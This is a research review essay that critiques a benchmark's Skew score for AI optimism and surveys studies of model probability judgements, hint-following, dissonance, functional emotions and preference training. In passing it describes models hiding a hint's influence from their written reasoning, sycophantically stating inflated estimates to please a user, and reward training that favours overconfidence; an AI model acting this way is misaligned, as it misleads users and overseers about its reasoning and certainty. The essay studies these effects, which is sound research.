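Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned good outcomes a probability of about 50% and bad outcomes about 56%, yet its Skew score counts as optimistic. Four of the six models rated bad outcomes as more likely than good ones, and three of those four have positive Skew scores. Ranking the models by the difference between the two estimates instead of by Skew also changes their order. Sonnet, the only model classed as a pessimist, ranks as more optimistic than Haiku and Gemini Pro 3.1, and Gemini Flash 3 moves from fourth to first.

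The difference isn't a measure of bias either, because it depends on how likely the outcomes really are. If 70% of students like the one in the scenario pass, a perfectly accurate model would show a difference of +40. One way to combine the two answers is to average the success estimate with 100% minus the failure estimate. This gives an overall chance of success of about 51% for Gemini Flash 3 and about 46% for Gemini Pro 3.1, with the other four models in between. All six estimates would be too high if 40% of such plans succeed in real life, and too low if 60% do. The real rate is unknown because the people in the scenarios are invented.

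The difference allows rough comparisons between models because they all judged the same scenarios. Gemini Flash 3 was about five points more hopeful than Gemini Pro 3.1, whatever the true rate is. That gap is much smaller than the 21 points between the highest and lowest Skew in the same table. The gap between Flash 3 and GPT-5.4-mini is too small to mean much, particularly as Cho and Koshiyama elsewhere give slightly different figures for GPT-5.4-mini that would cut its difference from 1.5 points to 0.3.

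The same problem affects their self-debiasing test, in which they warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. They compare this drop of about 3.6 points with the model's Skew of 10 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But they don't report Skew after the warning, and the average can't cover both kinds of question, because 49.5% would then mean that Skew was already −1 before the warning. Even a successful warning might not have changed Skew, which would have stayed the same if GPT-5.4 had lowered its success estimates by five points and raised its failure estimates by five.

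So the test shows that a warning can lower some of one model's estimates, but it doesn't show whether the warning made them less biased. The same caution applies to Cho and Koshiyama's comparison of pretrained and chat models, which also relies on Skew.

### Overestimating whatever the question names

If Skew doesn't measure optimism, the positive scores need another explanation. The simplest is that many models overestimate the probability of whatever event a question mentions, whether that event is a success or a failure.

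Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this tendency suggestibility. They suggest that a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and the same to the claim that he was born in 1990. They argue that this isn't entirely irrational, because someone making a claim can be weak evidence for it.

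One study tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was overconfident on 1,000 trivia questions. The researchers generated ten candidate answers to each question, asked the model separately whether each was correct, and added up its confidence in them, adjusting for answers that meant the same thing. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It often did, and it tended to be higher for questions the model got wrong, about which it presumably knew less.

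Their remedy is to divide the confidence in each claim by the total for all the competing claims. Applied to the averages in the table above, this lowers GPT-5.4-mini's confidence in good outcomes from 57.3% to 50.7% and Haiku's from 49.8% to 46.9%, so neither model looks especially optimistic.

Suggestibility would account for much of what Cho and Koshiyama found. Its effect should disappear when the scenario states the probability, as in Skew. It should also be stronger in smaller models, which know less, and most of the developers' smaller models did score higher. But both patterns could have other explanations. On Kunda's account, motivated reasoning also biases conclusions most when the evidence is ambiguous, and small models differ from large ones in many other ways. Suggestibility also can't explain the negative scores of Opus and Sonnet, which seem to underestimate whatever the question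 names.

One possible reason for such differences is that models vary in how readily they agree. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, a habit known as acquiescence. A similar habit in a model could raise its estimates for both success and failure. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models and found that in English they leaned towards "no", but Cho and Koshiyama incorrectly cite it as a study of a bias towards "yes" in four models.

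Braun took questions about legal texts with two possible answers, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, and reworded them as yes/no questions. In English, all five models shifted towards "no". GPT-4o, for instance, chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version, but answered "no" 2,145 times when asked whether the first option was right. Asking "Do you disagree...?" reversed the meaning of "no", but four of the five models still answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version, so they favoured the word itself rather than disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

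*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". If the same is true of probability estimates, some models would have a positive Skew and others a negative one without any of them being optimistic or pessimistic. This is only an analogy, because a yes/no answer isn't a probability, and Llama 3.3-70B doesn't fit the pattern. It moved towards "no" when Braun asked in English whether the first option was right, but it has one of the highest Skews in OptimismBench.

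Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, studied probabilities directly. They asked four older models, including GPT-4, about the weather and politics in 2025, and found that their estimates broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. One proposed explanation is that a model behaves as if it had drawn a few samples from what it knows and then mixed them with a prior centred on 50%:

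average estimate = (N × p + β) ÷ (N + 2β).

Here p is the probability implied by the model's information, N is the number of samples, and β is the strength of the prior. With N = 6 and β = 1, for example, every estimate moves a quarter of the way from p towards 50%.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain and a 30% chance of cold weather without rain. The chance of rain or cold is then 80%. The model would give 50%, 35% and 72.5%, so the first two estimates add up to 85%, which is 12.5 points more than the third. Zhu and Griffiths found this kind of error. The same pull toward 50% doesn't cause this error for an event and its opposite. An 80% chance of passing becomes 72.5% and a 20% chance of not passing becomes 27.5%, which still add up to 100%.

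A pull towards 50% therefore predicts a Skew of zero. Zhu and Griffiths didn't ask about events and their opposites, so their results don't show whether the older models would have had a positive Skew. The results do show that probability estimates can be incoherent for reasons unrelated to good or bad news.

The newest evidence comes from neutral problems. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, records such as a machine's inspection log and asked separately for the probability of each possible fault. For every model, the typical total was within two percentage points of 100%. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked four other models for the probability of each option in sets of three, where exactly one option had to be true. The three estimates added up to 100.3% on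 average.

One of Jhang's four models was Qwen3-8B, whose estimates had often added up to more than 100% on trivia, so newer and better models probably don't explain the whole difference. Both Potash and Jhang used problems that a model could solve from the information given, and estimates may start to exceed 100% when a model has to guess. Neither study used scenarios like OptimismBench's, and Potash reports the typical size of the deviation but not its direction, so we can't tell from their results what Skew the newer models would get.

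Jhang's results also show that estimates can be inaccurate individually and still add up correctly. The total was almost exactly right, but the separate estimates were off by 8.4 points on average.

Inconsistent answers are still a sign that a model's estimates may be wrong. Potash compared each model's direct estimate of an event's probability with the estimate implied by its other answers. In all seven models, larger gaps between the two tended to come with larger errors relative to the correct probability. A large Skew, positive or negative, may similarly indicate that a model's estimates are unreliable.

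Adding neutral events to OptimismBench could show whether the desirability of an outcome affects a model's estimates at all. Each of the benchmark's 60 scenarios currently has a good outcome and a bad one. If a model also overestimates the probability of both outcomes in a neutral pair, such as the next customer paying by card or not paying by card, its Skew has nothing to do with desirability. The dispute over belief updating in people depended partly on the same kind of test.

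The wording of the published examples is also a problem, because the good outcome is a plain statement and the bad one adds "not", as in "passes" and "does not pass". A model that handles statements containing "not" differently could therefore seem to treat bad outcomes differently. Asking about misfortunes as well would solve this, since "is burgled" is the bad outcome and "is not burgled" the good one. Garrett and Sharot did something similar with people by asking half of their questions about misfortunes not happening.

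### Importance and advice

Cho and Koshiyama also ran a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios to see whether the bias carries over to other tasks. In one task, the models rated the importance of the opportunities and the risks in a situation. In the other, they rated how strongly they would recommend an action, such as attempting a difficult recipe for dinner guests, and the alternative, such as sticking to familiar dishes. All ratings ran from 0 to 100, and the formula for Skew was the same.

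All seven models had positive scores for importance, from +16.2 to +42.3, but six had negative scores for recommendations, from −13.2 to −69.6. The exception was Mistral Large, which scored +5.5 for recommendations. GPT-5.4, for example, scored +21.1 for importance and −37.4 for recommendations. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models favour opportunities when they judge importance and caution when they give advice.

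The figures don't support that interpretation, because opportunities and risks can both be very important, so the two ratings need not add up to 100. A positive score means only that a model gave high ratings overall. Llama 3.3-70B's −69.6 for recommendations means that its ratings of the action and the alternative averaged about 15 out of 100. It recommended neither strongly, and the score doesn't show which it preferred. An adviser who rates studying for an exam at 85 and neglecting it at 5 would score −10, even though that advice isn't timid.

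The pilot shows that a model's score depends heavily on the task, which is a good reason not to treat Skew as a general trait but weaker evidence that the stated probabilities are meaningless. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inferred a model's belief from many of its responses, then checked how much of that belief a single stated probability could capture. For the best models, that probability accounted for over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. Asking a capable model for a probability is therefore a reasonable way to learn what it will say and do elsewhere, but the number still has to be compared with something outside the model.

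### Forecasts with known outcomes

Researchers can compare a model's forecasts with real events. To show that the model is optimistic, they would need to find both that its forecasts for wanted outcomes are too high and that its forecasts for unwanted outcomes are accurate or too low.

In the start-up study described at the beginning, models predicted success far too often. But the study had no matching set of bad outcomes, so a habit of saying yes could explain the result just as well as optimism.

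Forecasting studies usually include both good and bad outcomes without separating them. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. With a plain prompt, the forecasts averaged 45.3%. This average doesn't measure optimism, because a "yes" would be good news on some questions, such as whether researchers would develop a vaccine, and bad news on others, such as whether the social media company X would go bankrupt.

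Schoenegger and colleagues also tried 37 other prompts. Warnings about overconfidence and anchoring made almost no difference to accuracy, and a prompt telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning significantly reduced it. None of the three warnings against bias was about optimism, but the results suggest that telling a model to avoid a bias does not reliably improve its forecasts. These results are better evidence on that point than the self-debiasing test with GPT-5.4, because the researchers could check the forecasts against what happened.

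*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of human forecasters, comes much closer to the right design. It analyses Manifold, a website where users bet play money on each other's questions. The price of a bet works as a probability. Many users ask about their own lives, for example whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday.

Chen and colleagues collected 6,150 of these personal questions. The final prices implied that 49.4% of the answers would be yes, but only 45.0% were. Prices were nearly accurate for questions about outside events, such as elections and sport, implying 42.8% when the actual figure was 41.9%. Part of the gap between the two kinds of question arose because their prices differed. When the researchers compared questions at the same price, the gap was 2.2 points.

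They then looked at personal questions about things the person would not want, such as falling ill or relapsing into a bad habit, and found that these were not overpriced. People also tend to judge a possibility as more likely when someone describes it explicitly, but if this suggestibility alone explained the overpricing, the traders would have overpriced illnesses and relapses too.

The traders' bias therefore depended on whether the outcome was good or bad for the person. It may still not have been wishful thinking. Chen and colleagues point out that traders might share the person's hopes, or might know the person's plans and little else. A trader who knows only that a stranger plans to finish a thesis by Friday can't take into account any deadlines the stranger has missed before. The evidence slightly favours the second explanation. Traders who had dealt with the person before might have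 been expected to share those hopes, but they were no more biased than strangers. The person also supplied 38% of the late trading that moved prices towards the right answer, compared with 9% from the people who posted questions about outside events. But the comparison of wanted and unwanted outcomes was exploratory, and the researchers couldn't assign people's goals at random.

A language model reading a founder's business plan is in a similar position to those traders. It has information about the intention but not the history, so its assessment could be too optimistic even without motivated reasoning.

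Researchers could ask language models the same questions, as long as the models had no access to the answers. They would need to ask both how likely each outcome is to happen and how likely it is not to happen, then compare the forecasts with the results separately for wanted and unwanted outcomes. A model that overestimated the chance of wanted outcomes and underestimated the chance of unwanted ones, under both wordings, would be optimistic in a sense that Skew can't detect.

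## The view that models reason from something like a motive

Even if researchers showed that a model's forecasts were optimistic, they would still have to explain why. One answer is that the model reasons from something like a motive. This is more plausible if a motive is defined by what it does than if it has to be a felt desire, since nobody knows whether language models feel anything.

On this functional definition, a motive is an internal state that favours a conclusion before the reasoner has weighed the evidence and then shapes the reasoning. The shop owner's hope counts because it affects what she remembers and how hard she looks for flaws in bad news. A state that had the same effects in a model would count too, whether or not the model had feelings or consciousness. Hussain, Mata and Wulff defend a similar approach in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*.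 They argue that people who dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors should specify which capacity the models lack and give evidence that they lack it.

The definition needs one addition, because an ordinary expectation, such as a hopeful prior, also favours a conclusion in advance. Unlike an expectation, a motive depends on how desirable the conclusion would be. If the owner stood to gain from the shop's closure, her motive would lower her estimate, but her expectation would stay the same. Evidence for a motive in a model therefore has to show a state that exists before the reasoning starts, steers the reasoning, and changes with how desirable the conclusion would be.

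### Whose motive it would be

The claim that a model has a motive can mean that the network itself favours certain outcomes, whatever it is writing. It can also mean that the model is playing a character who favours them, or that it has adopted the user's wishes as its goal.

These claims predict different things. Suppose the hopeful owner asks a model to play a sceptical bank manager and judge the shop. If the motive belongs to the network, the estimate should stay high. If it belongs to the character, the estimate should fall, because the bank manager has no reason to hope. If the model serves the user's wishes, the estimate should fall when a rival shopkeeper asks the same question instead of the owner.

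The claim about a character is the easiest to defend. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the assistant to a character in a novel that the model is writing. Developers can't specify how this character should behave in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. Helpful people are often encouraging, and a model could give its assistant that trait even if nobody asked for it. A novelist can write a hopeful shopkeeper without caring about the shop, but she still has to work out what a hopeful person would notice and overlook. Similarly, a character's motive could steer a model's reasoning even if the network had no motive of its own.

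The claim about the user's wishes describes something close to sycophancy, but a model can be sycophantic without motivated reasoning. For example, it might reason its way to 58% and then say 75% to please the owner. If the owner's hope instead affected which facts the model considered, 75% would be its honest estimate, reached through a biased search.

### Reasoning towards a hinted answer

Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment with hints provides the most direct evidence that a model's internal state can predict a biased answer before any reasoning appears. They tested three small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, on four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, AQuA (algebra problems), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA. For each question, they tried hints towards each option, one at a time. In some hints, an expert favoured the option. In others, the option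 appeared in an earlier reply that the model seemed to have written, or a metadata tag marked it as correct.

The earlier reply changed the most answers and the metadata tag the fewest. Hints changed answers least often on the algebra problems and much more often on the common-sense questions. This difference fits Kunda's point about ambiguous evidence, but any other kind of influence would probably produce the same pattern. Chance probably doesn't explain the switches, because the models always produced their most probable next token and rarely switched to an option that the hint didn't favour.

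The written reasoning often leaves out the hint, so Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes. These are classifiers that predict something about a model from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For the expert and metadata hints, they first removed every response whose reasoning contained a word such as "hint" or "expert".

They then applied the probes before the model had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer with an AUC of 65% to 82%, depending on the model, the questions and the type of hint. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen switch higher than a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing would give 50%. A narrower test compared switches only with cases in which the model would have picked the hinted option anyway. On this test, the probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano,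 which was given all of the reasoning, and probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better.

Mirtaheri and Belkin used other probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. At the end of the reasoning, these probes were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing, and they did well even when the model had rejected the hint. The researchers also measured probe accuracy throughout Qwen's reasoning on MMLU questions with an expert hint. In one layer, accuracy was 99% at the start, fell almost to the level of guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it prepares to answer.

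These results resemble a person deciding first and finding reasons afterwards, but they may have more ordinary explanations. A model is easier to sway when it is uncertain of the answer, so a probe could predict many switches just by detecting that uncertainty. Following the hint may also be sensible, because an expert's opinion is evidence. A student who follows a teacher's tip without mentioning it in her written answer has hidden her real reason, but she needn't have wanted that answer to be right. Probes also show only that information is present in the activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the model uses the features their probes detect, and propose altering those features as a next step.

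### Sticking to an earlier position

Models followed a hint most often when it looked like their own earlier answer. In people, the wish to be consistent, or to have been right, is itself a motive. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) looked for something similar in models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, and let it reconsider. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it could not. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

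In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying.

A wish to have been right could explain why Gemma stuck to its answers, but not how it responded to disagreement. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, advice that contradicted that answer lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. Advice that agreed raised its confidence by roughly the right amount. If agreement is good news for someone who wants to be right, this is the opposite of what Garrett and Sharot found in people, who updated more on good news than on bad. GPT-4o also stuck to its answers and overreacted to disagreement.

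The best-known claim that a model behaves as if it wanted to be consistent concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are said to feel when their beliefs clash with what they do. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is dangerous but, instead of quitting, finds fault with the evidence or thinks of a grandmother who has smoked heavily and reached 90. In a classic experiment, people write an essay against their own view and then move towards the position they defended, supposedly more if they feel they chose to write it.

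Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, adapted this experiment for GPT-4o. In each of 150 conversations, GPT-4o wrote an essay praising Vladimir Putin, criticising him or explaining the normal distribution, and then rated him on four questions. The researchers told it not to base its ratings on the essay. Its ratings still moved about two standard deviations in the essay's direction, compared with the neutral topic.

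Lehr and colleagues recognised that this might have nothing to do with consistency, since a model's output depends on all the text already in the conversation, and praise may lead to more praise. So they ran another 900 conversations. In half of them, they told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table gives GPT-4o's average ratings, in standard deviations from the average across all the conversations.

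| Essay | No choice | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Neutral topic | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Criticising Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The essays had a larger effect when GPT-4o had supposedly chosen them. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain this. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self.

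Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment three times, supplying the essay themselves in some conversations. GPT-4o's ratings moved in the essay's direction whoever had written it. This is strong evidence that the basic effect doesn't require a wish to be consistent with one's own behaviour. But they didn't repeat the free-choice experiment, whose result is harder to explain. They argued that small changes in wording often have odd effects on models, and telling GPT-4o that it can choose does change the wording. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and said that new data invalidated the critics' evidence.

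The comparison with people is also weaker than it first seemed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, a replication across several laboratories found no effect of choice on people's attitudes. If people don't reliably show the effect, GPT-4o may have learned it from the many texts that describe it. It would then be playing a person as psychology textbooks portray one, which fits the claim about a character better than the claim that the network has its own motive.

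### States that resemble feelings

A wish to be consistent could make a model keep a pessimistic estimate just as easily as an optimistic one. For optimism, a model needs a state that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then averaged its activations for each emotion. The resulting patterns of activity, called "emotion vectors", could be measured in the model or added to its activations to steer it.

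They also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into scores like chess ratings. The scores ran from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to 2,465 for "be trusted with something important to someone". Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher, and those that activated "hostile" scored lower. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. These states therefore affect the preferences the model expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues call them "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any feeling.

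The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even this label goes too far. When a person is afraid, her attention narrows, she decides faster, and she is motivated to escape for as long as the episode lasts. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, where they think emotion vectors influence the output in the same way as any other feature of the context. Evidence of lasting changes in how a model processes information would persuade them, whatever the model is made of.

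*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) raises a related objection. Predicting human writing requires representing human emotions well, so steering would work even if a model represented those emotions without having any. Evidence of the model's own emotions would have to track its own history and circumstances. Sofroniew and colleagues' findings partly support this objection, because the vectors followed the emotion relevant to the current passage and did not persistently track any one character. But as *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate representations for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. A model playing a bank manager would need something like this to keep the manager's feelings separate from those of a hopeful owner.

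Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that steering can affect a model's choices even after it is switched off. They had models write short passages about two "zones" with meaningless names such as K7 and M2. The models then processed the same passages again while the researchers added a positive or negative vector to the activations for one zone only. The researchers then switched off the steering and asked which zone the model would rather continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition, so only the model's stored computations about it could change the choice. In five of the seven models, a more positive vector made the model favour that zone more. When the researchers asked which zone it would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the steering hadn't just made one name more likely to come up.

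One of these models, OLMo-2-32B, could also use a tool to remove the steering. It did so on about 35% of turns when the steering was strongly negative, compared with 4% to 5% when it was positive and about 7% when the vector was random. It didn't seek positive steering.

The results give less support to the idea that the model has a motive of its own. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steering her visits changed the model's choice about as much as steering its own. The model also predicted that Sam, who had never visited either zone, would share the preference. It seems to have stored the positive state as a fact about the zone rather than as a memory of its own experience. A model might similarly treat a shop's survival as good no matter who owned it, though treating survival as good is different from predicting it.

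In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Eight of the nine generally rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in a similar task rated the two about equally strongly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated wins of £6 or more about +50 and losses of the same size about −26. A pretrained version of Llama 3.1-405B showed the same tendency, so post-training is unlikely to be the only cause.

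The ratings seem to have little influence on what the models do, although they look like a promising basis for optimism. The difference mostly disappeared when models chose between a gamble and a certain amount, and their ratings didn't reliably explain their choices better than the sums of money did. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, one showed no significant difference and the other rated losses slightly more strongly. On the functional definition, a motive has to affect reasoning, so ratings that change this easily and rarely affect choices are weak evidence of one. They also measure how good a win would be rather than how likely it is.

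### Motives that come from training

All these results could be products of training and still reflect a motive, because training could be how a model gets one. Berg and Kaiser repeated their test on copies of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages. The hidden state had little effect on the pretrained model's choices and only a small effect after instruction tuning. Most of the increase came during preference training with DPO. The vector that separates good from bad was present after pretraining and hardly changed afterwards. The model seems to have learned during preference training to act on a distinction it could already represent, perhaps because positive states tended to accompany the preferred responses.

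Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement learning can itself produce self-justifying reasoning. The same tendency can be both a training artefact and a motive, because the first term describes where it came from and the second describes what it does. A dog that fetches its lead because its owner has always rewarded this with a walk still wants the walk. If the optimism in a model's estimates began in preference training, that would support the preference-training explanation without ruling out a motive.

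The word "motive" would mean very little, though, if it covered every bias from training. Some biases may be only habits, such as answering questions about small businesses cheerfully and with high estimates. Suppose a model says that a shop will do well because it is on a busy street, and the owner then says the street is about to close to traffic. A model with only a habit has no reason to defend its conclusion, and may repeat the high estimate or lower it to fit the evidence. A model with a motive should look for new support, such as loyal customers or a cheap lease, and question the news about the street. It should also stop defending the conclusion if the shop's success became undesirable. The studies of hints, essays and steering didn't test for this combination.

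### From a hinted answer to a hopeful one

The main objection to this view is that rationalising a hinted answer isn't optimism. Option B in a quiz is neither good nor bad news, and Mirtaheri and Belkin's models argued for whichever option the hint favoured. Given a hint that the shop would fail, they would presumably have argued for failure just as readily. Explaining optimism requires showing why the conclusion is so often pleasant.

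The best reply is that the hint only stands in for whatever usually supplies the conclusion. If a model can settle on an answer early and then argue for it, anything that leads it to settle on the good outcome would make it optimistic. The owner's obvious excitement could do this, and so could the encouraging character the model is playing. Berg and Kaiser's results suggest a possible mechanism, since a hidden positive state made a model favour one of two otherwise equivalent options. On this view, the same process produces both the rationalised quiz answer and the hopeful forecast.

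The reply shows that motivated optimism is possible in a model, but it combines findings from different models and tasks. Berg and Kaiser measured which zone a model chose, not how likely it thought anything was. The hint experiments don't show that a good outcome can affect a model's reasoning the way a hint does. In OptimismBench, the models gave a sentence or two of reasoning with each number, so a motive had little room to act through the written reasoning. It could still act before the model writes anything, which is when Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes found their signal.

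Researchers could test the missing link by combining these methods. They could give a model two versions of the same facts about a shop, one in which its survival would be welcome and one in which it would be unwelcome, and ask for the chance of survival in each. If the model had a motive, its estimate should be higher in the first version, and a probe should be able to predict the difference before the model starts reasoning. Suppressing the state the probe found should then bring the two estimates together. If the estimates differed but suppressing the state changed nothing, the probe would have found a by-product of the bias, not its cause.

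## The view that preference training produces the bias

A model could give hopeful estimates without wanting anything, simply because hopeful answers scored well in training. This explanation is attractive because the mechanism is well understood and can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Experiments show that preference training can make a model express more confidence, but it is harder to establish whether it also makes a model more hopeful.

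### From raters' choices to a reward

Consider again the rater who chooses between a warm answer that ends with an estimate of 75% and a cooler one that ends with 58%. Developers fit the reward model to many such choices, about all sorts of requests. They adjust its scores, r, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

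The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater will pick the first response. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 1 gives 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response one point below, so fitting pushes the scores towards the order that raters preferred.

Raters often disagree. If 55 out of 100 choose the warm answer, the average loss is smallest when σ of the gap equals 0.55, which means a gap of log(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. The reward model's scores then accurately reflect the raters' slight preference for the warm answer.

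### How a slight preference grows

Developers then train the chat model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable for text somewhat like the text it learned from, and a model with no penalty can wander into strange responses that happen to score well. The training tries to maximize

average reward − β × average of log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)].

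Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y to request x, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) ÷ β).

Each response's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

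Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the warm answer and the cool one, the reward gap is 0.2 and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the warm answer by e², or about 7.39, so its probability rises from 50% to 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or about 88%, although only 55% of raters preferred it. The model's average estimate for the shop rises from 66.5% to 73%.

It stops there because each unit of probability moved from the cool answer to the warm one gains 0.2 in reward, while the penalty for each further unit grows as the model drifts. The two balance when β times the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change equals 0.2.

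The size of the effect depends heavily on β. The model would give the warm answer 55% of the time at β = 1, as often as raters chose it, and 98% of the time at β = 0.05. Real training runs are short and may not reach this optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The result also depends on how often the starting model gives the warm answer. If it did so only 5% of the time, the same reward would raise that to 28%. Preference training can therefore strengthen a hopeful slant from the pretraining text, but it can't produce an answer that the starting model has no chance of giving.

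DPO uses the same mathematics. It defines a response's reward as β × log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)] and uses that reward in the pairwise loss. Rearranging the definition gives the same formula for the optimum, apart from the rescaling, so a 55–45 split among raters gives the same 88–12 result.

These formulas include nothing about what later happened to the shop. Accuracy counts only if raters notice and reward it. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to assert things they cannot know, such as when a parcel will arrive. His essay is philosophical and reports no experiment, but others have tested the part about confidence.

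### A reward for confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the first detailed test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They started with RewardBench, a standard collection of requests that each come with a better and a worse response. They attached a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) on a scale from 0 to 10. They then gave reward models two copies of the same response that differed only in this score.

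Given two copies of the same response with different confidence scores, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the response was the worse one of its pair. When Leng and colleagues attached high scores to the worse responses and low scores to the better ones, the reward models picked the worse response much more often than before. The preference for high scores persisted but was weaker when the request didn't explain the confidence scale.

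They also compared two chat models before and after preference training, one with RLHF and the other with DPO. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so the differences came from preference training. On the CommonsenseQA questions, the earlier versions spread their confidence over a fairly wide range, while the later ones gave mostly high scores. Five other sets of questions showed the same pattern.

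To test whether rewarding confidence makes models more confident, Leng and colleagues ran RLHF on two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and changed how the reward treated confidence.

Their first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on good and bad responses with high and low confidence scores attached. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used.) The reward model learns to favour high confidence on the good responses and low confidence on the bad ones.

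The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5).

Here r is the score for the response with its confidence statement removed, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the recent average is 0.5, a response that scores 1 gets an adjusted reward of 1.4 when the model stated 90% confidence and 0.6 when it stated 10%. A response that scores 0 gets −0.4 at 90% confidence and 0.4 at 10%. High confidence now increases the reward only when the response scores above the recent average.

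The table shows Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA when it answered without writing out any reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers by stated confidence. The last column adds this error to the accuracy, which gives the model's average confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Approximate average confidence |
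|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 93% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 94% |
| RLHF with requests for confidence scores, reward uncorrected | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 100% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 82% |

The third row is the best evidence that the reward caused the confidence. In that version, a quarter of the single-turn training requests asked the model to state its confidence, and the reward model still had its bias. The model ended up claiming near-complete certainty almost every time. Its scores also became nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with a right answer scoring higher than a wrong one about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

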